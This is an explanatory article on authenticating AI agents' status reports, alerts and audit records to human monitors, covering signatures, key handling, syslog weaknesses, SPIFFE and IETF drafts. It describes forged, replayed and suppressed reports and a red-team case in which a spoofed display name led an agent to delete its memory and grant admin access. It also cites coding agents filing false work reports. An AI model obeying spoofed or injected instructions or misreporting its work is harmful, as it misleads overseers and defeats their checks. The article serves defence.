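# Authenticating status reports, alerts and audit records from AI agents to human monitors

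## What AI agents report, and what a human monitor must be able to check

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model, usually a large language model, works on a task by taking actions as well as writing text. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's models, counts as an agent any AI system with tools for acting, such as running code, calling other programs over a network or messaging other agents. The model only produces text. A second program, the runtime (often called the harness), finds the requests for tools in that text, known as tool calls, carries them out and returns the results to the model, which then chooses its next step. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes this loop for the coding agent Codex roughly as planning, editing code, running tools such as tests, observing the results, repairing what failed,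 updating documentation and status, and repeating.

An agent can repeat that loop for a long time while the people responsible for it do something else. In Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, the median stretch of unattended work lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. At OpenAI, whose staff are far from typical users, the median employee had agents running for 2.5 hours on one day in June 2026, according to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026). Employees at the 99th percentile reached about 71 hours a day by running several agents in parallel.

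In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers and found that they rarely watched an agent live and relied on plans, test results and change summaries. Twelve of the 17 worked at one company, and they mostly gave their agents small tasks, which made watching less necessary. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) write in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that the closing report is often the only account a developer reads before accepting the work. They found a false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports they sampled. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to judge an agent's operations while it is still running, because some actions can't be undone by the time it finishes.

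### Three kinds of signal

A signal is any message an agent uses to inform its human monitor, the person who reads these messages and can step in. For example, a hospital might have an agent that backs up its eleven databases every night. While it runs, the agent sends a short "still running" message, called a heartbeat, every 30 seconds. It also sends an alert when a backup fails and a closing report each morning, and it stores an audit record for every tool call. The human monitor is the database administrator on call, who is asleep for most of the run.

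In a status report, the agent states that it is running, how far it has got, or that it has finished. The heartbeats are the smallest status reports. Software counts the 120 sent each hour and raises a warning when they stop; nobody reads them individually. The closing report is also a status report: "All eleven databases backed up, last one finished at 04:52."

An alert is a message that something needs a person's attention now, such as "02:14, backup of the pharmacy database failed, disk full." It becomes less useful the longer it goes unread. An administrator who sees it at 02:20 can free space and restart the backup. By 08:00 the pharmacy is already entering the day's prescriptions, and it is too late to make a clean copy from that night.

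An audit record is a stored entry of what the agent did, when, and under whose authority, such as "02:13:58, ran the backup tool on the pharmacy database under the database team's standing order, result: disk full." Perhaps nobody opens it until a patient's file goes missing months later, so it has to convince a reader who was not there and may not work for the hospital. That is already hard with today's tools. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found an agent's operation history difficult to validate.

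The hospital is fictional, but AI agents already do this kind of work. Anthropic had its own model rate nearly a million tool calls for autonomy. The groups of calls rated near the top included system monitoring "during heartbeat checks" and watching email to alert operators to urgent business messages.

### The path from the model to the person

Between the failed backup and the administrator's eyes, an alert passes through seven pairs of hands, some of them software.

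| Step | What happens to the 02:14 alert | Who controls the step |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Reads the error message and writes the alert | The company that trained it and, in part, whoever wrote the text it reads |
| Runtime | Carries out the tool call that sends the alert | The hospital's IT staff, or a vendor that operates the agent for them |
| Signer | Attaches a proof of origin, using a secret key | Whoever holds the key, preferably a team whose machine the agent cannot reach |
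| Network | Carries the message, often through relays | The hospital and its internet and cloud providers |
| Collector | Verifies the message, stores it and passes it on | The hospital's monitoring or security team |
| Screen | Displays the alert on a dashboard or phone | The maker of the display software and whoever configures it |
| Person | Reads the alert and decides what to do | The administrator |

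The top of the table is the least secure part because a model writes in response to what it reads. An outsider who plants a sentence in a log file or an email can influence the alert before any key is used. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that injected text, like a stolen credential, can redirect an agent to other ends without changing the underlying model.

Some signals bypass the model. The runtime can send heartbeats itself and write an audit record each time it carries out a tool call. Such a heartbeat shows that the runtime is still running, though the model may be making no progress. The audit record comes from the program that made the call, so it does not depend on the model's account.

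*Signed Syslog Messages* (Kelsey, Callas and Clemm, 2010) is an internet standard for signing messages sent over syslog, a standard protocol for sending log messages between computers. It allows either the program that wrote a message or a separate program to sign it. A separate signer is safer for an agent, because if the secret key is in a file that the agent can open, the agent or anyone who has taken control of it can sign whatever they like. However, even a separate signer will sign a false message that the runtime passes to it, unless it can check the content.

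The signature protects a message only between the signer and the collector. If someone changes a sentence before it reaches the signer, it gets a valid signature, and if someone changes it between the collector and the screen, it still looks verified. Kelsey and colleagues also warn that a person may read a message before anyone has checked it.

### Five properties of a signal

Five properties of a signal matter to the person reading it: origin (who sent it), integrity (whether anyone altered it), freshness (whether it is current), completeness (whether any signals are missing), and truth (whether it is correct). Kelsey and colleagues designed their standard to help with the first four. The five are worth distinguishing because a signal can have any four without the fifth.

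Suppose a technician sees at 04:52 that the last backup is done and, trying to help, posts "all eleven databases backed up" under the agent's name, a minute before the agent's own report arrives. His message is true, current and unaltered, and no other message is missing. It lacks only *origin*, because the agent didn't send it. Sending a signal that appears to come from someone else is called spoofing. A channel that accepts the technician's message will also accept the same sentence from an intruder on a night when every backup failed.

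The sender of an agent's message also has to be identified precisely. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the trained model, the configured agent and the running process, and one configuration may run as thousands of processes at once. The administrator needs to know that the message came from the process doing tonight's backups, because a message from another copy of the same agent would be of little use to her.

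*Integrity* can fail by accident. Kelsey and colleagues note that relays may cut messages longer than 2,048 bytes. If a relay cuts the list of backup times from the end of a long closing report, the rest is still true, current and from the agent. The collector should reject the report anyway, because the same cut on another night could remove the line that mentions a failure.

*Freshness* fails if, for example, a faulty relay delivers the 01:00 heartbeat again at 03:00, alongside the one that was due. The agent is running, no signal is missing, and the old message is genuine and unaltered, but it is two hours old. In a replay, an attacker does this on purpose, stopping the agent and then sending recorded heartbeats so that the screen stays green.

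*Completeness* is a property of a series of signals more than of any single one. Suppose a morning report that ten databases were backed up is genuine, unaltered, current and true, but the 02:14 alert about the eleventh database never arrived. A tired reader who doesn't remember that there are eleven databases will take the report as good news. Audit logs can be missing entries in the same way.

Finally, the monitor must be able to check whether a report is *true*. Suppose the agent reports "all eleven databases backed up" after checking that eleven files exist, but one is empty. Yang and colleagues describe a similar real case, in which a coding agent sent off a fix and reported that the live system was "deployed and healthy". The healthy result came from an older version, and the new one had not yet started. A signature on that report would have passed every check. It would have shown who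 made the mistake, which is useful afterwards, but it would not have warned the reader that the report was wrong.

### Hashes, keys, certificates and nonces

Cryptography offers a few tools for checking the properties other than truth. They differ in what they prove and to whom.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a fingerprint. The common SHA-256 function returns 256 bits whether the input is one heartbeat or a year of audit records. The same input always gives the same fingerprint, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. If the administrator has the closing report's fingerprint from a source she trusts, she can hash her copy of the report and compare the two values. A match proves to her that her copy is the original, but not who sent it, since anyone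 who rewrites the report can also hash the new version.

Hash functions also become less secure over time. In 2010 Kelsey and colleagues required every implementation to support an older function, SHA-1, and recommended but did not require SHA-256. In 2017 researchers published two different files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint.

A message authentication code adds a secret. The signer and the collector share a key *k*. The signer computes a short tag from the key and the message *m*,

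*t* = MAC(*k*, *m*),

and sends it along with the message. The collector computes the tag again from what it received and compares the two. Without *k* nobody can feasibly produce the right tag, so a match proves to the collector that a holder of *k* made this message and that nobody has altered it since. An outside inspector is harder to convince. The collector also holds *k* and could have made the tag itself, so the tag cannot show an inspector that the record came from the agent's side and that the hospital did not invent it later.

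Digital signatures get round this by using a pair of keys. The signer keeps a secret key *sk* and publishes the matching public key *pk*. It computes

*s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*),

and anyone can then run Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which succeeds only if *s* came from *sk* and the message is still exactly *m*. The public key is enough for checking but useless for signing. A valid signature is therefore evidence for the collector, for the inspector, and for anyone else who has *pk*. In the standard by Kelsey and colleagues, the signer collects the hashes of many log messages into one block and signs the block, so that a single signature covers them all. What nobody can read off a signature is who was using the key. A party that controls a private key, Kelsey and colleagues write, "can sign anything it pleases."

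A public key is only a long number, so the collector needs a way to know whose it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular name, usually with an expiry date. The glossary of ITU-T, a telecommunication standards body, describes the issuer as "a security authority or trusted third party". The certificate proves the link between key and name only to people who trust that issuer.

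Kelsey and colleagues show the risk of having no such issuer. In their scheme, no higher authority signs the sender's certificate, so an attacker on the network can intercept the message that carries it and substitute her own. She can then change, add or delete log messages and sign the result with her own key, and every signature will verify. The only defence is for administrators to confirm that the key in the certificate is the one on the signer's machine.

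A valid signature does not show how old a message is. A heartbeat signed at 01:00 still verifies at 03:00, or a year later. One remedy is a nonce, a random number used only once. The collector sends a new nonce, say 128 random bits, and the signer includes it in the signed reply. Nobody could have guessed the number in advance, so the signer must have produced the reply after the collector asked. This convinces only the collector, because an outsider cannot tell when the collector chose the nonce.

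A nonce also works only in reply to a request, and the hospital's agent sends its heartbeats and alerts unasked. Those signals must instead include a time or a running number that the signature covers. Running numbers, which the signed blocks of Kelsey and colleagues contain, also help with checking completeness. If a collector holds messages 57 and 59, the numbers show that there was a 58. If nothing arrives after 59, though, the numbers alone do not show whether the agent sent a 60.

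## How unauthenticated reports are forged, replayed and blocked

Hashes, keys and signatures help only on channels that use them, and many channels that carry agents' reports use none. On such a channel, the collector has to accept or reject a message based on its bytes alone. Any rule that accepts a genuine message from the hospital's backup agent, however strict, will also accept the same bytes from an intruder who can work out what the message looks like. To prevent this, the genuine sender has to include something that nobody else could have made, such as a signature over a message with a fresh number in it, and the collector has to reject everything that lacks it.

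### Syslog and SNMP

Classic syslog sends log messages over UDP, the User Datagram Protocol, in which a computer sends single packets without first setting up a connection. The sender fills in the return address on each packet, as well as the time, the machine's name and the program's name. Any laptop on the hospital's network can therefore send a packet that appears to come from the backup server. An early draft from the IETF, the body that writes internet standards, described syslog as having "no mechanisms for ensuring anything about the messages" that arrive. The IETF's later *Transmission of Syslog Messages over UDP* lists sender authentication and message forgery first among its security considerations.

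*The Syslog Protocol* (Gerhards, 2009), the current standard, describes each attack separately. Timestamps alone don't stop a replay, because the attacker can change them to the current time before sending the recorded messages.

An attacker can also intercept and discard messages. Gerhards points out that people may not notice a missing status update, or may find it merely annoying, but if a critical message is lost, they may not learn of a serious problem while it develops. A third attack fills the collector's disk with false messages. The collector can overwrite its oldest records when space runs out, but it then loses records that somebody may need later.

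Gerhards warns that an attacker can also exploit the truncation of long messages to hide vital information. Agents are vulnerable to this because their alerts often quote text from other sources. If an alert begins with a file name that an outsider chose and ends with the word "failed", a long enough file name pushes "failed" past the length limit, and it is cut off.

Gerhards explains that requiring syslog to guarantee delivery can be dangerous, because a sender that has to wait for the collector may bring its whole machine to a standstill when the collector stops accepting messages. An attacker who blocked the hospital's collector could then stop the backups too. A sender that knowingly drops messages and reports the loss later is safer. The standard still supports UDP but recommends TLS, the protocol that also secures web traffic. TLS encrypts and authenticates each connection between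 two machines, so a relay between the sender and the collector can still change the messages it passes on.

Administrators use SNMP, the Simple Network Management Protocol, to monitor routers, printers, servers and power supplies, which send a short message called a trap when something goes wrong. In versions 1 and 2c, the only proof of origin is the "community string", an unencrypted password included in every message. Many devices shipped with the string set to "public". Anyone who intercepts one message can read the password and then send traps in any device's name. The 1990 standard for version 1 explicitly leaves out any discussion of security. Version 3 added separate keys for each user and a check on the age of messages, but older equipment often still runs the earlier versions.

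### Webhooks and chat names

Newer agents are more likely to report through a webhook, a web address that a program sends a request to when something happens. If the requests aren't signed, anyone who knows the address can send a report. The address then works as a password, but people seldom treat it like one. They paste it into configuration files, source code and support tickets, and web servers write it into their logs. A former employee with an old copy of the settings can still send a false report that a backup succeeded.

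Display names are the weak point in a chat program because users can usually change them. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty researchers tried to break a handful of AI agents that had email accounts, file access and places on the chat service Discord. One agent, Ash, found a researcher's requests for other people's information suspicious and referred the researcher to its owner, Chris. The researcher changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash refused because Discord also gives every account a permanent ID, and the ID was still the researcher's.

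The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash could not access the earlier conversation from that channel. It relied on the name and the tone of the messages, and accepted the researcher as its owner. It complied with requests to shut down, to delete the files that held its memory and tool settings, and to give the researcher administrative access.

Ash trusted a message because of the name on it, as the person at the hospital does, but here the message went from a human to an agent. The case involves one agent and an attacker who was looking for a weakness, so it shows that the attack can work but not how often it would. An easy partial fix is for the owner to write their permanent ID into the agent's instructions. Shapira and colleagues note that this works only on Discord and gets harder when an agent uses several platforms. People are in some ways more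 vulnerable than Ash was, because chat programs usually show them the name and picture but not the ID.

### Keys that several agents share

An API key is a long random string that a program sends with each request to show that it may use a service. The key travels with the message, whereas the key for a message authentication code is not sent. Encryption can hide an API key from eavesdroppers, but it doesn't help when several agents share the same key. The key then shows only that the sender is one of its holders, any of whom can write any agent's name in the message's name field.

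Suppose the hospital's backup agent shares one key with the agents that sort email and order supplies. An outsider who gets the email agent to follow instructions hidden in a message can have it send reports in the backup agent's name. If the staff find out and cancel the key, they cut off all three agents. The old audit records also won't show which agent did what.

The most quoted figures on this practice come from Otsuka and colleagues, who write that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, while the rest use shared API keys (45.6%) or credentials inherited from people. They took both numbers from *State of AI Agent Security 2026*, a report by Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents. The survey was done in December 2025, according to Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026). The polling firm Opinion Matters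 questioned 500 people in the US and 250 in the UK, all technology executives or heads of technical teams at firms with at least 250 employees.

The two figures don't fit together the way Otsuka and colleagues present them. Quinn's *1.5 Million Enterprise AI Agents At Risk of 'Going Rogue'* reports 46% for API keys, 44% for generic tokens and around 18% for mutual TLS, a stricter method in which both sides present certificates. These add up to about 108%, so some firms must have given more than one answer. A firm can treat its agents as independent identities and still have some of them on a shared key, so the 45.6% is not a subset of the remaining 78.1%.

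Accounts of the survey differ on how many agents are monitored. Gravitee (2026) announced that 47% are *not* actively monitored, while Quinn writes that firms monitor or secure only 47%.

*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), a survey by the industry association Cloud Security Alliance, found that 43% of organisations run agents on shared or generic service accounts and 31% let them act under a human user's identity. Only 36% give an agent its own identity, and these groups overlap. When asked how clearly they could tell an agent's actions from a person's, 68% chose an answer weaker than "very clearly". However, 69% agreed at least somewhat that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or initiator.

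The second survey, by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), had 285 respondents in autumn 2025. Of these, 44% used or planned to use fixed API keys for agents, and 28% could reliably trace an agent's actions to a person or system everywhere they operated.

Companies that sell identity or agent management products paid for all three surveys, and they have an interest in alarming results. Still, the figures for shared or fixed credentials all fall between 43% and 46%, though the questions differed. These figures concern the credentials agents use to get into systems. A firm that lets agents share a key for access seems unlikely to give each one a separate key for signing its reports, but none of the published results shows this directly.

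### What each attacker can do

An attacker's options depend on their position in the channel. The table assumes plain syslog, except in the row on shared keys, where the collector requires an API key over an encrypted connection. It also assumes the eavesdropper can send packets as well as read them.

| Attacker | Forge | Alter | Replay | Delay | Suppress | Flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider who can reach the collector | Yes | No | Only messages they already have | Only by flooding | Only by flooding | Yes |
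| Eavesdropper | Yes, with the right names and wording | No | Yes | Only by flooding | Only by flooding | Yes |
| Someone who controls a relay | Yes | Yes, on the way | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Another agent with the same key | Yes, in any holder's name | No | Its own messages and any it can read | Only by flooding | Only by flooding | Yes, until someone cancels the key |
| Administrator of the log store | Yes, by adding records | Yes, after storage | Yes, by copying old records | Yes, by holding records back | Yes, by deleting records | Yes |

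An outsider who can't read the traffic has to guess what a genuine message looks like, and may give themselves away by using the wrong machine name or an odd phrase. An eavesdropper can learn these details by listening for a night. Gerhards notes that people like plain-text syslog messages because they help in tracing faults, and that attackers can read them just as easily.

Encryption stops eavesdroppers from reading the messages, but it doesn't stop the attackers in the last two rows, who are already inside. The administrator of the log store has the widest powers over audit records but fewer over alerts, because they can't reach an alert that goes straight to someone's phone. An agent can gain an administrator's powers by accident. If the hospital lets its backup agent delete old logs to free up disk space, that agent can also delete the record of its own mistakes.

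Delaying an alert can do as much harm as suppressing it, and delay is easy to overlook because the message eventually arrives, complete and unaltered.

### A forged success and a suppressed alert

Suppose an outsider has got onto the hospital's network, and the pharmacy backup fails at 02:14. The agent's alert reaches the administrator immediately, but at 02:31 the outsider sends one packet in the agent's name saying "Pharmacy database backed up on second attempt." The administrator sees a failure followed by a recovery, which is common with backups, and goes back to sleep. In the morning the agent's closing report lists only ten databases, so the outsider follows it with a "corrected" report that lists eleven.

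Forged reports do more harm if software also acts on them. Suppose the hospital keeps seven nightly copies of each database, and a script deletes the oldest copy whenever the collector records a success. If the pharmacy backup keeps failing and forged success reports keep arriving, the script deletes one good copy each night while the screen stays green. After seven nights, no copies are left.

Suppose instead that the attacker controls a relay and drops the 02:14 alert, so the administrator sleeps through the failure. The closing report still arrives but lists only ten databases. If she notices that one is missing, she has lost one night's copy and still has the copy from the night before. The attacker could drop the closing report too, but she expects it every morning and might well ask where it is.

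In this example, the forgery is easier than suppressing the alert and more harmful. It takes a single packet from almost anywhere on the network and creates a false belief that can last for weeks. It does leave evidence, because the collector has stored a message that doesn't appear in the agent's own logs. Suppressing the alert requires control of a relay and does less damage on any one night, but it leaves no message to investigate. UDP also loses packets even without an attack, so the administrator may blame the network for the missing alert.

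For other jobs the order would be reversed. If the agent monitored the blood bank's refrigerator temperature, the hospital could lose its stock before the morning report was due because of one missing alert. An outsider without access to a relay can get a similar result by sending twenty false failure alerts every night until the administrator mutes them and so misses the genuine one.

If the collector required signatures, it would reject the forged success and the twenty false alarms. In the suppression case, it would still receive nothing at 02:14, and it would need heartbeats or sequence numbers to detect the missing message.

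### Forged and replayed public alerts

Forged alerts have also gone out over public warning systems. The US Emergency Alert System lets the authorities interrupt radio and television programmes with urgent warnings. On 11 February 2013, intruders used it to announce that the dead were rising from their graves. Several stations broadcast the message, including KRTV in Great Falls, Montana. The intruders had logged in over the internet to the boxes that stations use to receive and insert alerts, some of which still had their factory passwords. The Federal Communications Commission, the US broadcasting regulator, told stations to change the passwords immediately. Few viewers probably believed the message, but the intruders could have sent a false evacuation order in the same way.

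A proper password would have kept these intruders out of the boxes, but the alerts that stations broadcast and pick up from one another had a deeper weakness. Each alert begins with a short burst of data that gives the type of emergency, the area, the time and the station that sent it. All of this information is public and the burst contains no signature, so a receiver cannot verify who sent a well-formed burst on the right frequency.

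In October 2014 a US radio programme, *The Bobby Bones Show*, accidentally replayed a national emergency alert when it broadcast a recording of the alert tones from a 2011 test. Equipment at some other stations treated the recording as a live national emergency and passed it on, setting off alerts in several states. The data in the tones gave the day and hour but not the year, and some of the equipment did not check the date strictly enough to reject it. The broadcaster agreed to pay a $1 million penalty.

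### Spoofing and untraceable actions in the threat lists

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, issued a top ten for AI agents in December 2025. Traficom, Finland's transport and communications agency, summarises it in its guide *Cybersecurity of AI agents* (2026). Three of the entries are relevant to false reports. ASI03, identity and privilege abuse, includes the misuse of stored credentials. ASI07, insecure communication between agents, covers messages that an attacker intercepts, manipulates or spoofs. ASI09 covers attackers who exploit people's excessive trust in an agent's recommendations.

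A forged report to a human monitor falls between the last two entries on the list. It is a spoofed message, but it goes to a person, who mistakenly trusts something the agent never sent. Someone working through the list entry by entry could secure the traffic between agents and leave the alert channel to the administrator's phone unchanged.

The top ten also has no separate entry for actions that nobody can trace, but OWASP's longer catalogue, *Agentic AI: Threats and Mitigations*, lists "repudiation and untraceability" as threat T8 and identity spoofing as T9. Repudiation means denying an action when the records can't prove otherwise. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore also lists identity spoofing as T9 in its October 2025 draft addendum on securing agents. Otsuka and colleagues cite the addendum together with its authentication controls.

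Sharing one key among the three agents exposes the hospital to both threats. An attacker who controls the email agent can forge a report of a backup that never happened. And if the backup agent deletes the wrong file, the vendor that operates it can blame one of the other two agents.

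## Giving each agent an identity that can be checked

To tell its backup, email and ordering agents apart, the hospital has to give each one a credential that the other two can't use. Organisations have done this for staff and servers for decades, but it is harder for agents. Otsuka and colleagues point out that anyone with a model's files can run many copies of it at once. Agents often keep no memory between sessions, and the same model can respond differently to the same input, so an agent's answers can't identify it the way a fingerprint identifies a person. Some agents also exist only for seconds, so they need a credential almost immediately, with no person involved in issuing it.

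### Four things a name can refer to

The name "the backup agent" on a dashboard could refer to the trained model, the configured agent or the running process. Otsuka and colleagues add a fourth meaning, the authority that a person or organisation has delegated to the agent, and warn that confusing the four leads to choosing the wrong safeguards.

| What the name refers to | At the hospital | Typical evidence | What it leaves open |
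|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | The language model the agent uses | A fingerprint of the model's weights | Which of the model's many users sent the message |
| Configured agent | The instructions and tools for nightly backups | A fingerprint of the system prompt, the agent's standing instructions | Which copy sent the message |
| Running process | The process that started at 01:00 tonight | A short-lived certificate | What the process will do next |
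| Delegated authority | The database team's standing order | A signed token | Which process is using the authority |

A signal should carry the identity of the running process, because the administrator may have to stop that process. The other three are worth including as signed details. If tonight's report is false because of a badly written instruction, she can use the configuration to find other copies with the same fault. An audit record also needs the authority, since its reader will want to know who allowed the action.

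### How a running process gets its certificate

Otsuka and colleagues consider SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone) and related IETF work the most mature option for authenticating agents. SPIFFE is an open standard for identifying running programs, or workloads. Each workload gets a SPIFFE ID, a name that consists of the organisation's domain and a path such as "backup/nightly". SPIRE is free software that issues certificates for these names. According to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts*, it consists of a central server that signs the certificates and a helper on every machine that runs workloads. This helper is called an "agent", but it contains no AI.

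An administrator first registers the workload by creating an entry. According to SPIFFE's *Registering workloads*, the entry contains the SPIFFE ID, a parent ID and one or more selectors. The parent ID determines which machine's helper may obtain the identity. The selectors are properties a process must have to receive it, such as running under the account "backup" and having started from a particular container image (a packaged set of program files).

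The helper then has to prove that its machine is legitimate. SecureW2's *Workload Identity*, a guide from a certificate company, lists the kinds of evidence the helper can use: the cloud provider's data about the machine, readings from a security chip, or tokens from Kubernetes, a system for running containers. If the server accepts the evidence, it gives the helper its own certificate and a list of the workloads entitled to run on that machine.

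When the backup process starts at 01:00, it requests an identity from the helper. The helper gets the process's account and image from the operating system and compares them with the selectors on its list. If they match, the process receives a private key and a certificate for the name "backup/nightly". Because the process doesn't need a password to make this request, the agent's settings don't contain one that someone could steal.

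The certificate lasts an hour by default. The helper replaces it before it expires, without restarting the workload (KubeDojo tutorial, *Module 4.8*). A backup that runs until 05:00 therefore uses several certificates in one night, all with the same name.

The identity is only as precise as the selectors. If the only selector is the account "backup", any script that the AI agent writes and runs under that account can get the agent's identity from the helper. Two copies of the agent that match the same entry also get the same SPIFFE ID. To distinguish tonight's process from a test copy, the hospital can register each run under its own name, or have the signer add a run number to every report.

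### What the IETF drafts add

A SPIFFE certificate shows which program is running, but not on whose behalf or with what permissions. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is the main attempt at the IETF to cover all of this for agents. The text that the IETF (2026) published in July combines existing protocols and defines no new ones. It mainly uses WIMSE, the IETF's architecture for workload identities that work across different systems, and OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets, for example, a calendar app read someone's appointments without their password. In OAuth, the program shows the service an access token as proof of permission.

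The March version called fixed API keys "an antipattern for agent identity", according to SecureW2's *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates*. That version gave each agent exactly one WIMSE identifier, which may be a SPIFFE ID, and required credentials tied to a key.

Anyone who holds an ordinary access token can use it. A proof-of-possession token contains a fingerprint of its owner's public key. The sender signs each request with the matching private key, and the service checks both the token and the signature. A thief who finds the token in a log file can't use it without the private key.

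That signature may not cover the report's content. In DPoP, a common proof-of-possession method for OAuth, the sender signs the request's address, type and time but not its content. The collector learns who made the request, but a relay that decrypts and forwards the traffic could still change "ten databases" to "eleven". HTTP Message Signatures, which the draft also draws on, can cover the content.

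Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the draft in April and noted that it includes "dual-identity credentials", which tie an agent to its owner. If the hospital's backup agent belonged to an outside vendor, for example, the credential would show this, and the administrator would know whom to call at 02:20. They also found that the draft left important security questions unresolved.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed a credential that names the agent, the person who delegated to it, its permissions and its limitations. In a hypothetical example, an agent that handles only text logs in to a medical portal with a doctor's credentials. The portal gives it a patient's full file, including a video the agent can't process. The agent bases its diagnosis on the text, and the doctor overlooks its standard caveat that it did not use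 all the information. If the credential had stated the agent's limits, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

None of the IETF texts is a standard yet. The WIMSE working group adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, and by 9 September 2026 a working-group version called AIMS (Agent Identity Management System) had replaced it. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, not that it has approved the content. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026), a February draft with an expiry date of 1 September, also proposes independent identities for agents.

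*Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026) is an individual draft, which anyone may submit and which has no formal standing. Sharif reports checking over 1,900 servers that offer tools to agents through the commonly used Model Context Protocol. By his count, 99.4% had no cryptographic identity checks, message signing or replay protection. He works for a security company and cites a secure version of the protocol as the remedy, so the figure needs independent confirmation. It also covers tool servers rather than the channels that carry agents' reports.

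### Agent Cards and decentralised identifiers

Two other approaches are meant for agents that interact without prior arrangement. In Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol introduced by Google, an agent publishes an Agent Card that lists its skills and how to reach it. Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (2026) compares the Agent Card to a business card, because anyone can print one that says "doctor".

A2A allows cards to be signed, and Red Hat's developers connect these signatures to SPIRE. When the agent starts, a small program obtains a certificate from SPIRE, puts the card into a fixed format, signs it and includes the certificate. A verifier checks the signature, and this check fails if someone has changed even one character of the card. The verifier also traces the certificate back to the organisation's SPIRE server and reads the SPIFFE ID.

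The card's signature proves which workload published it, but not that the description is true. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by the security firm Trustwave in which a malicious agent attracted most of the tasks by exaggerating its skills, without faking its identity. Red Hat describes how an attacker who controls the system that builds the software can put an altered card into a genuine workload, which will then sign it. The developers are exploring a second signature from the build system to prevent this. A signed card also doesn't authenticate the agent's later reports, which need their own signatures.

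A decentralised identifier (DID) is a name that its holder creates from a key pair, without a central registrar. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) argue that central registration suits agents poorly, because agents are copied and retired at machine speed across platforms that don't trust each other.

In the AgentDID system, the party responsible for an agent, called its controller, generates the agent's keys and records its DID on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain. An issuer then checks claims about the agent, such as its permissions, and signs them. To verify the agent, another agent sends it a nonce and asks for evidence of its current conditions, such as workload. The first agent signs its reply, and the verifier looks up the public key on the blockchain to check the signature. Xu and colleagues tested the system on a trial version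 of the Ethereum blockchain and report delays of seconds and fees below one US dollar.

The system is described as "trustless", but its security analysis assumes that the controller and the issuer do their jobs correctly. A decentralized identifier (DID) by itself shows only that the same key is still in use.

| Method | What the verifier must trust | What a successful check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
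| SPIFFE certificate | The SPIRE server, the machine and its helper, and whoever wrote the selectors | Which model and instructions the process uses |
| Agent Card signed through SPIRE | All of these, plus the system that built the card | Whether the agent has the skills it advertises |
| AgentDID | The blockchain, the controller and every issuer whose claims matter | Whether the agent will act as the claims suggest |

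A DID would add little for the hospital, which runs both the agent and the collector and so already has an issuer that both can trust. DIDs are more useful when the agent belongs to another organisation and neither side accepts the other's issuer. Even then, the administrator needs someone she trusts to tell her whose DID it is.

### Keeping the key away from the agent

All three methods assume that only the right party can use the private key. If the key is stored in the agent's files, anyone who copies the agent copies the key too, and the copies can sign as each other. An instruction planted in an email might also make the agent send the key to an outsider.

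With a stolen key, the outsider can sign reports on their own computer at any time. They can include the current time and the next running number, so the forged reports pass checks on freshness and completeness as well as origin. The genuine agent will eventually use the same running number, and the duplicate may be the first sign of the theft. The key doesn't let the outsider block genuine reports or change the ones already in the collector.

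The hospital should therefore keep the key in a separate signer, under an account that the agent can't use or, better, on another machine. SPIRE gives a private key to the workload it has identified, so the hospital should register the signer, not the agent, for the reporting identity. The agent or its runtime sends each report to the signer. The signer identifies the process that sent it, adds that process's name, the time and a sequence number, and signs the result.

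An intruder who takes over the agent can still get the signer to sign false reports. But they can't copy the key, and they can no longer sign once the administrator stops the process. They also can't choose the name, time or sequence number on a report. The signer keeps its own list of what it signed.

Project Navi, a small company, proposed a similar separation for coding agents in a comment on US government plans for agent identity. The proposal puts the agent in an untrusted container, and a hardened broker and a privileged runner in two others.

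Who runs the signer also matters. If the vendor that operates the backup agent holds the key, it can sign flattering reports about its own product. If the hospital holds the key, the vendor can claim in a dispute that the hospital wrote the reports. An independent signer avoids both problems but adds another party that can fail. Nguyen and Husain (2026) make this dependence on who holds the key explicit in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, where an agent can't deny an entry in the signed log of agents' actions as long as nobody has stolen the organisation's signing key.

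### Rotation, revocation and backdated signatures

Replacing keys at regular intervals (rotation) limits how long a stolen key is useful. If certificates last one hour, a thief who has copied only the key can use it for at most an hour. Rotation doesn't help while the intruder is still on the signer's machine, because they can copy each new key. The SPIRE server's signing key needs stronger protection than any agent's key, because anyone who steals it can issue certificates in every agent's name.

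If the hospital discovers a theft before the certificate expires, it can revoke the certificate by telling all verifiers to stop accepting it. An attacker who controls a relay might block that message. The collector must then either reject everything, possibly including a genuine alert, until it has a current revocation list, or keep using an old one. An expiry date needs no such message, but the verifier has to check it. In attacks simulated by Nguyen and Husain, agents received requests with expired certificates. When the agents didn't check the expiry date, the attack failed in only 54% of trials, because the model happened to refuse the request, whereas it always failed when they did check.

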